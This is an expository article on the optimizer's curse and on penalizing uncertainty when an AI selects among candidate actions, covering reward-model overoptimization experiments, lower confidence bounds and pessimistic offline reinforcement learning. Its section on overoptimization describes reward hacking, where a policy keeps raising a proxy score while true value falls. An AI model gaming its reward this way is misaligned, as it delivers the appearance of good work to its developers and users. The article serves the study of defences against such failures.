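# Penalizing uncertainty and variance when an AI selects among candidate actions

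## Why taking the highest-scoring action favors overestimated ones

Many AI systems choose an action by scoring a list of candidates and taking the one with the highest score. The candidates might be a dozen draft answers to a medical question, or a warehouse robot's possible next moves. The scores are estimates, so some are too high and others too low, and an action with an inflated score is more likely to end up at the top. Statisticians, reinforcement learning researchers and people working on AI safety have proposed rules to counter this. Most of them lower the score of an action whose value is poorly known or whose possible results vary widely. A few instead limit how hard the system searches for a high score. Overestimation matters for safety because a very harmful action can score highly simply because the data behind the score contain nothing like it, and a system that always takes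 the highest-scoring action will tend to pick it if it is on the list.

A system chooses among n candidate actions. Action i has a true value μᵢ, which measures what the designers actually care about, and a proxy score Vᵢ, which is the system's estimate of μᵢ. The system takes the action with the largest Vᵢ and never observes the μᵢ. The true value is an average over any remaining randomness, so a bet on a fair coin has a definite true value even though nobody knows how the coin will land.

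### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 candidate actions are each worth exactly 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest will be about 2.5 on average, even though the action it belongs to is worth 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The excess grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their figures, which show that the top score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and 1.54 with ten.

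To prove this in general, let i be the action with the highest score V and j the action with the highest true value μ. Then Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ because μⱼ is the largest true value, and Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ because Vᵢ is the largest score. If the scores are unbiased, Vⱼ − μⱼ averages zero, so Vᵢ − μᵢ averages at least zero.

The average excess is largest when all candidates have equal value. If three actions are worth −1, 0 and 1, the system picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the average excess falls to 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives this figure in place of the 0.22 printed in the 2006 article, which came from a simulation error. The corrected excess shrinks much more slowly as the differences in value grow. Shared errors also weaken the effect, because a wrong assumption that raises every score by the same amount gives no action an advantage.

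If all the errors are equally large and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the curse mainly makes the forecast too optimistic. The top-scoring action still has the highest expected value, but that value is lower than its score.

### When some actions have larger errors

When the errors differ in size, the choice itself becomes biased toward candidates with larger errors. If ten of the 100 worthless candidates are unfamiliar, with errors three times as large as those of the other ninety, one of the ten wins about 90 percent of the time, and the average winning score rises to about 4.7. The ten are no better than the rest, but their scores vary more, so the highest score is usually one of theirs.

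When candidates differ in true value, favoring overestimated ones leads to worse choices. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programs whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The error in the estimates has a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programs and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Over ten thousand runs, the evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative program 93 percent of the time. An evaluator who considered only the grounded programs and took the one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives, although the two groups were equally good on average.

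Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before ranking, the analyst moves each estimate toward a prior guess, and moves noisier estimates further. The weight on the estimate is 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²), where the two σ are the spreads of the errors and of the true values. In titotal's example, the weight is 0.8 for grounded programs and 0.2 for speculative ones. With these weights, the evaluator picks a grounded program 90 percent of the time, and picks the better of the two groups' top-ranked programs 75 percent of the time, up from about 30. Outside a simulation, the two spreads are hard to know because nobody observes true effects or true errors. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction, similarly objected that the revised figures still depend on a prior that somebody has to supply. Much of the work on penalties can be read as an attempt to get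 the benefit of this correction with less knowledge.

### Overoptimization of reward models

In current AI systems, the proxy score often comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses so that it can predict such judgments with a numerical score. The candidates come from a base distribution, a source of actions that the designers already have and more or less trust, such as a language model that has not yet been trained against the reward model. The simplest selection rule is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and adjusts the language model itself until it produces high-scoring responses.

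Overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when harder selection keeps raising the proxy score while the true value falls. It is hard to measure because collecting many human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true value. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them.

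The gold score rose at first and then fell, under best-of-N and under reinforcement learning alike. For best-of-N it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the base distribution, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β. The divergence itself is log N − (N − 1)/N, so a thousand candidates amount to about 6 units and 60,000 to about 10. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted their results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and hence a gentler decline. Proxies that had learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers also tried a common precaution in reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence from the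 initial model. It acted like stopping the training early: the model halted sooner on the same curve, and the curve was no better. They caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

The simplest form of the optimizer's curse does not explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the true value plus independent normal noise, each further point of proxy score adds a fixed fraction of a point of true value, Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)). True value would then keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the model learned from, it will keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

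Unequal errors can also make the true value fall as the estimate rises. Given the spreads in titotal's simulation, a program estimated to save 225 lives saves about 86 on average, while one estimated to save 340 saves only about 80, because an estimate that high almost always belongs to a speculative program. But many faulty proxies do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is off by the same constant for every response, which leaves the ranking perfect. Errors matter for selection when they are larger for some actions than for others, and most of all when they grow in the direction the search moves.

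Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model method at larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M. In the idealized model behind the formula, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent, so a developer cannot expect to eliminate the problem by collecting more data.

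The same pattern also occurs with proxies other than reward models that learn from comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a rubric, a checklist of criteria for grading answers. During training on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent.

In all these experiments, the gold model is itself a reward model, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It may share blind spots with the proxies, and the experiments don't measure any gap between what labelers mark as better and what people actually want.

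### Three situations behind the phrase "high variance"

So far, "uncertain" has meant that a score may be far from the true value. The literature also uses words like "variance" and "risk" for actions whose scores are exactly right. A commuter choosing a route to work with an app that estimates each route's travel time can face both situations, as well as a third that is worse.

A commuter has driven the station road for years. The trip takes 20 minutes when the level crossing is open and 40 when a freight train blocks it, which happens on half of all mornings. The average is well established at 30 minutes, and another hundred trips would not narrow the spread. Outcome variance is this spread in results that remains even when the odds are fully known. Its common technical name is aleatoric uncertainty, the term Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in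 Machine Learning*.

The app estimates that the new bypass takes 25 minutes, based on two recorded trips. The real average might be 20 minutes or 40, and a week of driving the route would show what it is. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and that more data would reduce, is called epistemic.

The app estimates 22 minutes for the river road, based on thousands of trips whose times were nearly all within a minute or two of one another. Last night the road's bridge collapsed, so the estimate is now badly wrong, but any uncertainty the app computes from its records will be tiny. Machine learning models regularly make confident errors of this kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled with 83 and 88 percent certainty.

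A penalty on epistemic uncertainty lowers the ranking of the bypass but not of the station road. A penalty on outcome variance lowers the ranking of the station road, which is sensible if arriving late would get the commuter fired, but much less so if only the average time matters. Neither penalty lowers the ranking of the river road if the penalty relies on the same records. Consulting five apps would not help either if all five buy their data from one supplier, because they would share its errors. Models can share errors in the same way. A penalty can catch a harmful action only if something in the system detects that the action's value is poorly known, as with the bypass but not the river road.

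The example makes the two kinds of uncertainty look more separate than they are. A commuter who gets the freight timetable can predict blocked crossings that had seemed a matter of chance, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about adding a new feature to a dataset. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two words for several distinct quantities. It stresses that a model's uncertainty describes the model's own beliefs and doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. It also shows that a popular formula for epistemic uncertainty only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off.

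### The general form of the penalty

Most of the rules against overestimated actions have one shape. In place of the action with the highest proxy score V, the system takes the action with the highest value of

V(a) − λ·u(a).

Here u(a) measures how uncertain or widely spread the value of action a is, and λ is the penalty weight, which the designer chooses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the rule in this form for best-of-N selection among language model responses. If the designer makes λ·u(a) large enough that the true value very probably lies above the lowered score, that score is a lower confidence bound, for which theorists have proved guarantees.

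The earlier example of 100 worthless candidates shows what λ does. Let u be the standard deviation of each action's error, so that the ninety familiar actions lose λ points and the ten unfamiliar ones lose 3λ. Without a penalty, an unfamiliar action scores highest about 90 percent of the time. This falls to about half the time with λ = 1, about 15 percent with λ = 2, and less than 3 percent with λ = 3. At λ = 3, the system would almost never choose an unfamiliar action, even if one were excellent.

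This calculation assumes that the size of the system's errors is known. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that it gives no principled indication of how far to trust that number. A common substitute is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as u. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) takes the average of the members' scores and subtracts λ times their variance. It also tests a stricter rule that uses the lowest score any member gives.

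Hahami and colleagues derive both rules from one expression, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward and β is the weight that training puts on staying close to the base distribution. The expression approaches the average of r when β is very large and the lowest plausible value of r when β is very small. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

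Whatever its source, u can change which action the system takes only if it differs between candidates, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged.

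## Lower confidence bounds for a single choice

Pessimism takes its simplest form in a system that chooses once, using data it already has. The system takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound, V(a) − b(a), where the margin b(a) is wide enough that the true value μ(a) very probably lies within b(a) of the estimate V(a). Suppose it has three actions to choose from:

| Action | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
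|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Greedy choice, which ignores the margins and takes the highest estimate, selects B. Ranking by upper bounds also selects B. Ranking by upper bounds makes sense for a system that will choose many times, because trying an uncertain action produces data about it. The lower-bound rule selects A. C has the smallest margin, but its estimate is too low for it to be selected.

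The cautious system's choice, A, may turn out to be wrong. If A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 2.3, the cautious system gets 1.4 less than it would have by choosing B. If A is worth 1.1 and B is worth 0.7, the greedy system, which chooses B, gets 0.4 less than it would have by choosing A. The argument for caution is a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are, as long as the margins are right.

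### The guarantee

Assume that every true value lies within its margin. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this the "good event". Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound. Then

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ μ(a*) − [V(â) − b(â)]

≤ μ(a*) − [V(a*) − b(a*)]

≤ 2b(a*).

The first line holds because â is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than â. The third holds because V(a*) is below μ(a*) by at most b(a*). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and call the result folklore.

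The margin of the chosen action cancels, so the bound on the loss depends only on how well the system has estimated the value of the best action. Under greedy choice, the same reasoning gives a bound of b(a*) + b(â), and b(â) may be huge. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, describe a case where this matters. One action always pays 0.99 and supplies about half the data. The others pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each appears about half as often in the data as the one before. For almost any dataset size, there is a fair chance that some action has exactly one trial, and if that trial paid 1, the action looks better than the one that always pays 0.99. With 20 actions, the greedy system's average loss is at least 0.02 even with a million observations. The lower-bound rule's loss shrinks roughly as one over the square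 root of the number of observations.

The proof works for any comparison action, not just the best one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) states the result in this general form: the chosen action is at most 2b(a) worse than any action a. One good, well-understood action is therefore enough for a good result, even if the best action is poorly understood. If every good action is poorly understood, the guarantee is weak. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) points out that the rule never selects the best action if there is no data on it.

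The first line of the proof also shows that the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is the highest lower bound on the list. If the list includes a default action, such as doing nothing, with a value known to be 0, the rule will not choose anything worth less than 0 as long as the margins hold. Greedy choice and upper-bound choice do not guarantee this.

### Where the margins come from

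The simplest margins come from counting. Suppose the system estimates an action's value by averaging n observations, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Xiao and colleagues use

b = √(2 log(k/δ) / n),

where k is the number of actions. All k margins then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten actions and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.6 after four observations and 0.33 after a hundred. If the noise level is unknown, *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) suggests using the standard deviation in the data, or a known limit on it.

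The formula includes the number of actions, k, because an interval that is right 95 percent of the time for a single action is right less often for the action that comes out best among several. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in randomized product tests, where the confidence intervals for the changes that companies select for launch are often invalid. The margin grows slowly with k. After a hundred observations, it is 0.33 for ten actions and 0.45 for a thousand.

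Counting how often an action was tried doesn't help when nobody has tried it. A linear model describes each action by a list of features φ(a) and estimates its value as a weighted sum of those features. One margin that Li and colleagues discuss is β‖Σ^(−1/2)φ(a)‖, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data and β depends on the confidence level, the number of features and the amount of data. This margin is small for actions whose features resemble those common in the data. For example, if a drug's effect is linear in the dose, an untested dose between two well-tested doses can have a small margin.

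A Bayesian margin is some multiple β of the posterior standard deviation, the uncertainty that remains after the data have updated a prior. An untried action has a finite margin, set by the prior. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, examine an algorithm called FlatOPO, which uses β = √(5d log(1/δ)) for d features. With 50 features and 90 percent confidence, it subtracts 24 standard deviations, although 1.3 would be enough for a single action.

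A designer can also set margins without probabilities. Ben-Haim gives each estimate a rough error size s and supposes that the estimate could be off by up to h times s. The worst case for an action is then V − h·s. If the margins in the table serve as error sizes, B has the best worst case for h below about 0.7, A for h between 0.7 and 4, and C for larger h.

### When the margins are too narrow

Suppose the system subtracts only a fraction α of the margin it needs. Its loss can then be as large as

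(1 + α)·b(a*) + (1 − α)·b(â),

where b is the margin it should have used. This is the single-choice version of a theorem by Buckman and colleagues. With margins half as wide as they should be, half of the chosen action's true margin returns to the bound. A single action with an enormous error can therefore do serious damage even if the system understands all the others well.

The counting formula covers only random noise, so a margin can be too narrow for reasons that more data will not fix. If a confident tone sways raters, a thousand ratings will give a confident wrong answer a high estimate and a small margin. The lower-bound rule will miss this error, just as it would miss the collapsed bridge on the commuter's river road.

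### How shrinkage differs

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate toward a prior guess. It replaces the estimate with the posterior mean, the action's average value given the data and the prior. If the prior is right, the chosen action's score is then correct on average, which removes the curse. Shrinking also tends to demote poorly understood actions, but it isn't averse to uncertainty. Two actions with a posterior mean of 1 tie, even if one is certainly worth 1 and the other could be worth −5 or 7, whereas the lower-bound rule takes the certain one.

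A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up an example with boxes of gold coins. One box's label gives its exact contents, 50 coins. The labels on nine other boxes are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels is 60, although all nine boxes hold 45 coins. The nine labels vary about as much as they would from the dice alone, which suggests that the boxes hold similar amounts. An analyst who estimates the prior from the labels would expect about 49 coins in the box labeled 60, and would take the sure 50. The dice can inflate a label by as much as 19, so the lower bound for the box labeled 60 is 41, and the lower-bound rule leads to the same choice.

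If the sure box holds only 42 coins, the two methods choose differently. Shrinkage then picks the box with an expected 49 coins, while the lower-bound rule still picks the sure box.

Shrinkage treats an unfamiliar action much like a typical one, so its protection depends largely on the prior. If the margins in the table are standard deviations and true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, shrinkage selects B when the prior mean is above about 0.8 and A when it is lower. Shrinkage will steer a system away from unfamiliar harmful actions only if unfamiliar actions are already bad on average under the prior.

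Petrik and colleagues argue that subtracting a margin from the posterior mean is a mistake. In their example, the first action is known to be worth 0, and each of the others has a posterior mean β standard deviations above 0. Subtracting β standard deviations makes every lower bound 0, so a system that breaks ties in favor of the first action chooses it. With β = 2, each rejected action has a 98 percent chance of being better. In their simulations, FlatOPO did not beat greedy choice by posterior mean at any value of β.

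The comparison by Petrik and colleagues favors greedy choice in two ways. It measures regret, the shortfall from the best available action, so a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. They also evaluate each algorithm in simulation against the posterior it uses, so the prior is correct by construction. They agree that the lower-bound rule is right for a different goal, maximizing a low percentile of the chosen action's value. A designer mainly worried about harm has a goal closer to that one.

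### Whether pessimism is optimal

Xiao and colleagues asked whether statistical theory favors pessimism. They studied rules that rank actions by V + α/√n, where n is the number of observations of the action. A negative α gives lower-bound choice, zero gives greedy choice, and a positive α gives upper-bound choice. They first tested for minimax optimality. With the numbers of observations fixed, they compared each rule's average loss on its worst problem with the smallest worst-case loss that any rule could achieve. All three rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

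Lower-bound choice can lose up to 2b(a*), greedy choice up to b(a*) + b(â), and upper-bound choice up to 2b(â). Each of these is at most twice the largest margin among the candidates. In the worst case, the best action has the least data, and the lower-bound rule has no advantage.

The rules perform very differently on particular problems. In simulations with 100 actions, the lower-bound rule did best when 30 percent of the data came from a single good action, either the best or the tenth best. The upper-bound rule did best when the data included almost nothing on the top actions but enough on the rest to reject them. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions each, where the first action is better in one problem and the second is better in the other. A rule that leans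 toward the first action hardly ever errs when that action is better, but errs more often when the second is better.

To distinguish the rules, the researchers then divide the loss on each problem by the problem's difficulty, defined as the error to expect in estimating the best action's value even when one knows which action is best. By this criterion, the lower-bound rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the best action is better by 0.1 and has thousands of observations, while the only other action has one. The difficulty is then close to zero, yet the greedy system picks the worse action almost half the time.

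This criterion adds little to the guarantee. The paper's appendix shows that the difficulty is, within constant factors, 1/√n for the best action, which is the margin b(a*) without its logarithm. Dividing by it favors any rule that keeps its loss within a fixed multiple of b(a*), as the lower-bound rule does by construction. One could just as well divide by the largest margin among the other actions. The upper-bound rule would then do best, and the lower-bound rule would fail whenever the best action was the one with little data. Xiao and colleagues present the result only as a characterization of pessimism, which helps when the data are informative about the best action.

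More persuasive reasons for using the lower-bound rule come from the data and candidates a system is likely to face. When a random subset of the actions has plentiful data and the rest have almost none, the bound that Xiao and colleagues prove is better for the lower-bound rule than for the upper-bound rule, unless the subset is exactly the worst actions. With ten actions and five in the subset, the chance of that is 1 in 252. Pessimism should have a larger advantage when the data are records of what competent people did, since these usually contain good actions and seldom contain every bad one. Buckman and colleagues add that in most real tasks bad options far outnumber good ones and most options are poorly understood, so an option that looks best because of an overestimate is probably bad.

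These comparisons also leave out catastrophic actions. Xiao and colleagues assume that all values lie between 0 and 1, so the loss from picking the worst possible action is no larger than the loss from missing the best possible one. If some actions could be far worse than doing nothing, the lower bound on the chosen action's value is a stronger reason to use the lower-bound rule than these results about average loss.

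## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

Many systems, such as a program that adjusts a patient's drug dose every week, make repeated choices that change the situation they face next. Reinforcement learning describes each choice as a step in which the system, in state s, takes action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and its return is the total reward from following it. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns a policy from a log of past steps, such as hospital records or recordings of human drivers, and cannot try out actions while it learns.

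Trial and error corrects overestimates. A policy that favors an overrated action will soon take it, and the disappointing result lowers the estimate. Offline, the policy can't try the action, so the estimate stays too high. The error also carries over to earlier states, because most algorithms estimate an action's value partly from the estimated value of the state it leads to. Suppose every state offers ten worthless actions, whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and chance decides which state comes next. In the last state of a sequence, the best-looking action seems to be worth about 1.54. The estimate for the state before it includes that 1.54 plus another 1.54 from choosing among its own ten actions. Over 20 steps, the overestimate grows to about 31.

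### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, carry the lower-bound rule over to sequences of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. At each step h it does the following for every state and action:

1. It estimates the Bellman backup, which is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, E[r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)]. After the last step, V̂ is 0.
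2. It subtracts a margin Γₕ(s, a). The margins must be wide enough that, very probably, every true backup lies within its margin of the estimate.
3. It clips the result to lie between 0 and the largest total reward that the remaining steps could pay. This gives the pessimistic value Q̂ₕ(s, a).
4. The policy takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and that highest value becomes V̂ₕ(s), which the algorithm uses at the step before.

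A hypothetical warehouse robot chooses one of two rooms and then an action inside it. Only the action earns a reward. In room A, every action has hundreds of logged trials, and the best one has an estimated reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty margin of 0.05. In room B, each of ten actions has two trials and a margin of 0.7. All ten are actually worth 0.3, but chance has raised the highest estimate to 0.9. If the algorithm ignores the margins, it values room B at 0.9 and sends the robot there, where it earns 0.3. More data on the trip to room B would not help, because the error comes from estimating the actions inside the room. If the algorithm subtracts the margins, it values room A at 0.55 and room B at 0.2, so the robot goes to room A.

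To show what the penalty achieves in general, Jin and colleagues define an error ιₕ(s, a), the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ minus Q̂ₕ(s, a). A negative ι means that the algorithm has overestimated the action. The learned policy π̂ then falls short of the best policy π* by exactly

−Σ E_π̂[ιₕ] + Σ E_π*[ιₕ] + optimization error,

where each sum runs over the H steps. The optimization error is what the policy loses by failing to take the action with the highest Q̂, so it is at most zero here.

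The first sum, which Jin and colleagues call the spurious correlation, adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path. It is the optimizer's curse spread over many steps, because the policy favors states and actions that happen to look better in the log than they are. The second sum, which they call the intrinsic uncertainty, adds up the errors along the best policy's path.

Pessimism removes the first part. When the margins hold, Q̂ never exceeds the true backup, so ι is never negative and the first sum cannot add to the loss. The price appears in the second sum, because subtracting a margin makes the algorithm underestimate good actions too, by up to 2Γ. The total loss is therefore at most

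2 Σ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)].

This extends the bound of 2b(a*) for a single choice, and again only the margins along the best policy's path count.

Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the second part. Their proof applies to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d features. For these problems, the pessimistic algorithm is the best possible up to factors of d and the number of steps, H, but those factors are large. If K logged runs cover the best policy's path well, the bound on the loss is proportional to d^(3/2)·H²/√K, so keeping it constant while doubling the number of steps requires 16 times as many runs. The theorem assumes little about how people collected the log, but the log must come from the environment in which the policy will act. If the environment has changed since, as when the commuter's bridge collapsed, the margins are no longer valid.

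### How much the data must cover

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* measures coverage with a single number, C*. It is the smallest number C for which

d*(s, a) ≤ C·μ(s, a)

for every state and action, where d* is the share of its time that the best policy spends on that pair and μ is the pair's share of the data. If the log records the best policy itself, C* is 1. If the best policy spends 20 percent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 percent of the log, C* is at least 10. Pessimistic algorithms need a finite C* for one good policy. The usual guarantees for algorithms without pessimism need the same ratio to be bounded for every policy, including terrible ones.

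Greedy methods need the wider coverage because a single poorly covered action can mislead them, even when the data are excellent. The paper proves that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a single-choice problem in which the best action supplies over 90 percent of the data and greedy choice still loses almost 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Requiring the log to cover even one good policy is a strong assumption when sequences are long. If the people who produced the log took the right action half the time, and a single mistake led off the good path permanently, only one run in a million would stay on the path for 20 steps. The bounds are also weak over long horizons. For problems with S states, N logged steps and a discount factor γ, which gives less weight to rewards further in the future, the paper's bound is about √(S·C* / ((1−γ)⁵N)). With a thousand states, C* = 2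 and γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible return until the log holds about two billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of this requirement comes from slack in the proof. The paper's lower limit on how much return any algorithm must lose drops below the largest possible return after a few hundred thousand steps.

When the data come from experts, imitation can work better than pessimism. In a single-choice problem where the best action makes up more than half the data, the probability that the most frequent action is the wrong one falls exponentially with the amount of data. The lower-bound rule can match this only if its penalty for uncertainty is so large that it does badly on less expert data. With several states, this trade-off mostly disappears, and the lower-bound rule's loss falls about as fast as that of imitation when the data are nearly expert.

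### Penalties on learned dynamics models

Nobody knows how to compute reliable margins for neural networks. In 2020, two groups of researchers replaced them with measures taken from an ensemble of dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. The system learns these models from the log, then trains its policy on simulated sequences of steps, called rollouts. Without a safeguard, the policy learns to exploit places where the models wrongly predict high rewards.

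Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).

The penalized return provably never exceeds the true return if the uncertainty estimate u is at least the model's prediction error and the penalty weight λ is large enough. If rewards are at most 1 and error is measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, then λ = γ/(1−γ) is sufficient, where γ is the discount factor. This is 99 when γ is 0.99, so a 1 percent error incurs a penalty about equal to the largest possible reward for one step. The learned policy is then worse than any other policy by at most 2λ times the total u that the other policy would accumulate in the model. The policy that produced the dataset stays where the model is accurate, so the learned policy should do about as well or better.

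In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that this carries no guarantee. An overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the penalty in methods of this type as disagreement among models, which captures epistemic uncertainty. That description fits some later variants better than the original. A standard deviation predicted by one model is mainly an estimate of outcome variance. It would penalize the commuter's station road, but it would penalize the new bypass only if the network happened to predict a wide spread for unfamiliar inputs.

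Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a collection of logged data from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. On 12 datasets of running and hopping robots, MOPO averaged 36.7, against 23.5 for the same algorithm without a penalty, and it did better on 11 of the 12. On a log that mixed expert and mediocre runs of the halfcheetah robot, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3. On a similar log for the one-legged hopper, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, although imitating the log scored 111.9. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the data contains it.

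The penalty still allows the policy to go beyond the behavior in the log. In another test, the log contained runs of halfcheetah, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. The best logged run scored 1,809 on this task, the policy trained without the penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead divide all pairs of state and action into known pairs, where the model's prediction error is guaranteed to be small, and unknown pairs. Any unknown pair sends the imagined robot to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. In practice, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a pair counts as unknown when the largest gap between any two models' predictions exceeds a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues report the best results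 at the time on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset.

In their theory, the loss that remains with a large dataset depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. If it first does so at step T, the loss is at most 2γ^T times the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 73 percent of the largest return if T is 100 and about 1 percent if T is 500. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to situations the dataset covers. A hard cutoff may better suit a designer who worries about irreversible harm, since a large enough reward can always outweigh a soft penalty.

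*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the theory behind both methods assumes the reward function is known. The penalties therefore guard against errors in predicting an action's outcome. If the outcome of a harmful action is clear from the log, u is small, and the policy will take the action if a faulty reward function scores that outcome highly.

### Penalties on learned values

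Other methods do without a dynamics model and learn a Q-function, a network that estimates the return from taking an action and following the policy afterward. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, became one of the standard methods of this kind. It adds a term to the training objective that lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy would take and raises those of actions in the log. In a simple version, the term is

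α·(average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions),

and training makes it small. The method needs no measure of uncertainty, since it treats absence from the log as reason enough for a lower value. This also means that it pushes down an unlogged action even when the network could have predicted its value accurately from similar ones.

An ensemble of Q-functions could in principle tell these cases apart, and many researchers had tried to use one. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found a flaw in the usual method. A Q-function learns from targets, each made of a logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Usually, all members of the ensemble learn from one shared target, which uses the members' average minus their standard deviation. Sharing this pessimistic target can make the value estimates less cautious, even though it looks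 like the more cautious choice.

Penalizing uncertainty can raise some estimates, because changing a network's estimate for one action also changes its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the ensemble members disagree by 0.1 about action A and by 1 about action B, and that A's estimate rises by half of whatever the algorithm subtracts from B's. A loses 0.1 for its own uncertainty but gains 0.5 from B's penalty, so its estimate ends up 0.4 higher than it would have been without pessimism. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived this effect for very wide networks and simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear models. After they excluded cases in which learning would diverge, 221 runs contained at least one action that received a bonus instead of a penalty.

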